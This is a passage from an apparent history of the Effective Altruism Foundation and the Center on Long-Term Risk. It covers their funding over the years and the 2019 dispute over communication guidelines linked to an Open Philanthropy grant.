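Some of the work on the moral case for prioritising suffering has also moved elsewhere. After feedback from other effective altruists, EAF decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation that EAF didn't include among the successors to its projects, publishes on values as well as strategy. In an essay on its website, Ajantaival (2025) argues that reducing s-risks is worthwhile on many moral views, and that the field's association with particular views is one of its problems. CLR hasn't abandoned the subject completely, since its website menu still included "The case for suffering-focused ethics" in April 2026.

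### From individual donors to institutions

FRI cost nothing in 2013, because volunteers did all the work. Its expenses in 2014 were $28,422, or roughly CHF 26,000. This is slightly less than the CHF 29,204 that the Swiss associations recorded under "Research", and the difference may be the cost of their blog. The figures for CLR as an independent charity come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*:

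| Year | Organisation | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | FRI | – | 0 |
| 2014 | FRI | – | $28,422 |
| 2015 | FRI | – | CHF 72,261 |
| 2020 | All of EAF | – | $994,000 (budget) |
| 2022 | CLR | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | CLR | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | CLR | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |

In 2013 nearly all of the group's income came from individuals. The first large institutional grant with a published amount came in July 2019, when the American funder Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Spread evenly, the grant would have covered about half of EAF's 2020 budget. By June 2022 CLR had also received over $1.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. CLR names Macroscopic Ventures and Community Foundation Ireland as further institutional donors but does not give amounts.

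Individuals still give, but the official accounts combine their gifts with those of institutions, so the exact shares are unclear. Some of CLR's income may also have been money that EAF collected for it.

CLR's income remained unsteady even with larger funders. Because of a funding shortfall, it announced a much smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022, but it spent more in 2023. Presumably it had spent far less in 2022 than planned. Its income fell by almost a third between 2022 and 2024, and at the end of 2025 it was asking for $400,000 to pay for new staff and maintain a year's reserves.

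### The dispute over openness about values

On its grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work because speculative research focused on suffering could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF to emphasise goals that people with different values share.

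In the same year, EAF wrote guidelines on how to discuss the far future. It worked on them with Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy and one of the two people who investigated the grant. Simon Knutsson (2019), a former FRI researcher, objected to their contents and secrecy. In the guidelines, EAF encouraged writers not to promote the idea that the future will probably contain more bad than good. It asked anyone who insisted on discussing such questions to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the other side. The guidelines also applied to personal blogs and scholarly articles. The suggested references included Beckstead's own dissertation.

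Knutsson wrote that EAF essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Stefan Torges, EAF's co-director, also asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of one of his papers. A journal had already accepted the paper, which criticised moral views like Beckstead's. When Knutsson asked whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page. In a separate account of his exchange with EAF, Knutsson (2019) reports that Torges said he could not share more and later declined to discuss the matter.

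EAF defended the guidelines in its plans for 2020, saying that it wanted people who came to care about s-risks through its writings to be cooperative and to reject violence. It also pointed out that the restraint was mutual. Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked other writers on the far future to pay more attention to the concerns of suffering-focused people, and Bostrom, Ord and several leading organisations endorsed his text. EAF had by then made its own guidelines public, but it conceded that it should have done so sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

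A reader of the plans objected that the exchange was lopsided. Almost everyone already agrees that astronomical suffering would be terrible, so optimists could mention it with little harm to their own case, while EAF was asking pessimists to weaken theirs. EAF replied that both documents recommended acknowledging moral uncertainty, and that balanced arguments would persuade a larger number of effective altruists. That may be true, but the exchange was still lopsided, because only the pessimists had to play down a conclusion they believed.

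Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the real motive. Classical utilitarianism can imply that one should kill everyone if happier beings would take their place, yet its defenders had promoted it for years. This is a fair point about consistency, but there is a practical difference. An extremist who thinks the future will be bad only has to destroy, while a classical utilitarian one would also need happier replacements ready.

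EAF itself wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. The guidelines and the grant were therefore connected, but this doesn't show that the funder dictated the text or made it a condition of the grant. Knutsson didn't claim to have conclusive evidence for everything he suspected.

All of this happened in 2019. Only one episode in Knutsson's essay that involves people from EAF or FRI may predate 2016. He recalled that "some years ago" Lukas Gloor and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had discussed a compromise under which effective altruists would count suffering as perhaps two or three times as important as happiness. He didn't know whether they had agreed on anything. With those weights, the rich outcome in the example of the hundred people scores 800 or 700 and the quiet one scores 100, so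 the compromise would have favoured the optimists in that case.

It is reasonable to suspect that the group hid its aims behind the general name of effective altruism, although Knutsson did not accuse it of this. The German appeal of 2014 left out FRI and the far future, and EAF's board later gave FRI half of the money it was free to allocate. CLR says the group chose the name to coordinate effective altruists in the German-speaking countries, and it did so until 2018. Most of the money in the early years also went to other charities, and donations intended for bed nets were spent on them.

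The concern with suffering was also public. Tomasik's website had the word in its title, and Sentience Politics made reducing suffering a goal. But a donor who read only the appeal and gave to EAF without naming a project could easily have misjudged what the money would pay for. When EAF renamed itself in 2020, it again kept "suffering" out of its name and put the word in the tagline instead, explaining publicly that academics tend to associate it with direct charity and activism. By then its fundraising was more explicit than its name. In its plans for 2020, EAF set out the beliefs about suffering and AI that would make it a good choice for donors, and advised those who did not share them to give elsewhere.
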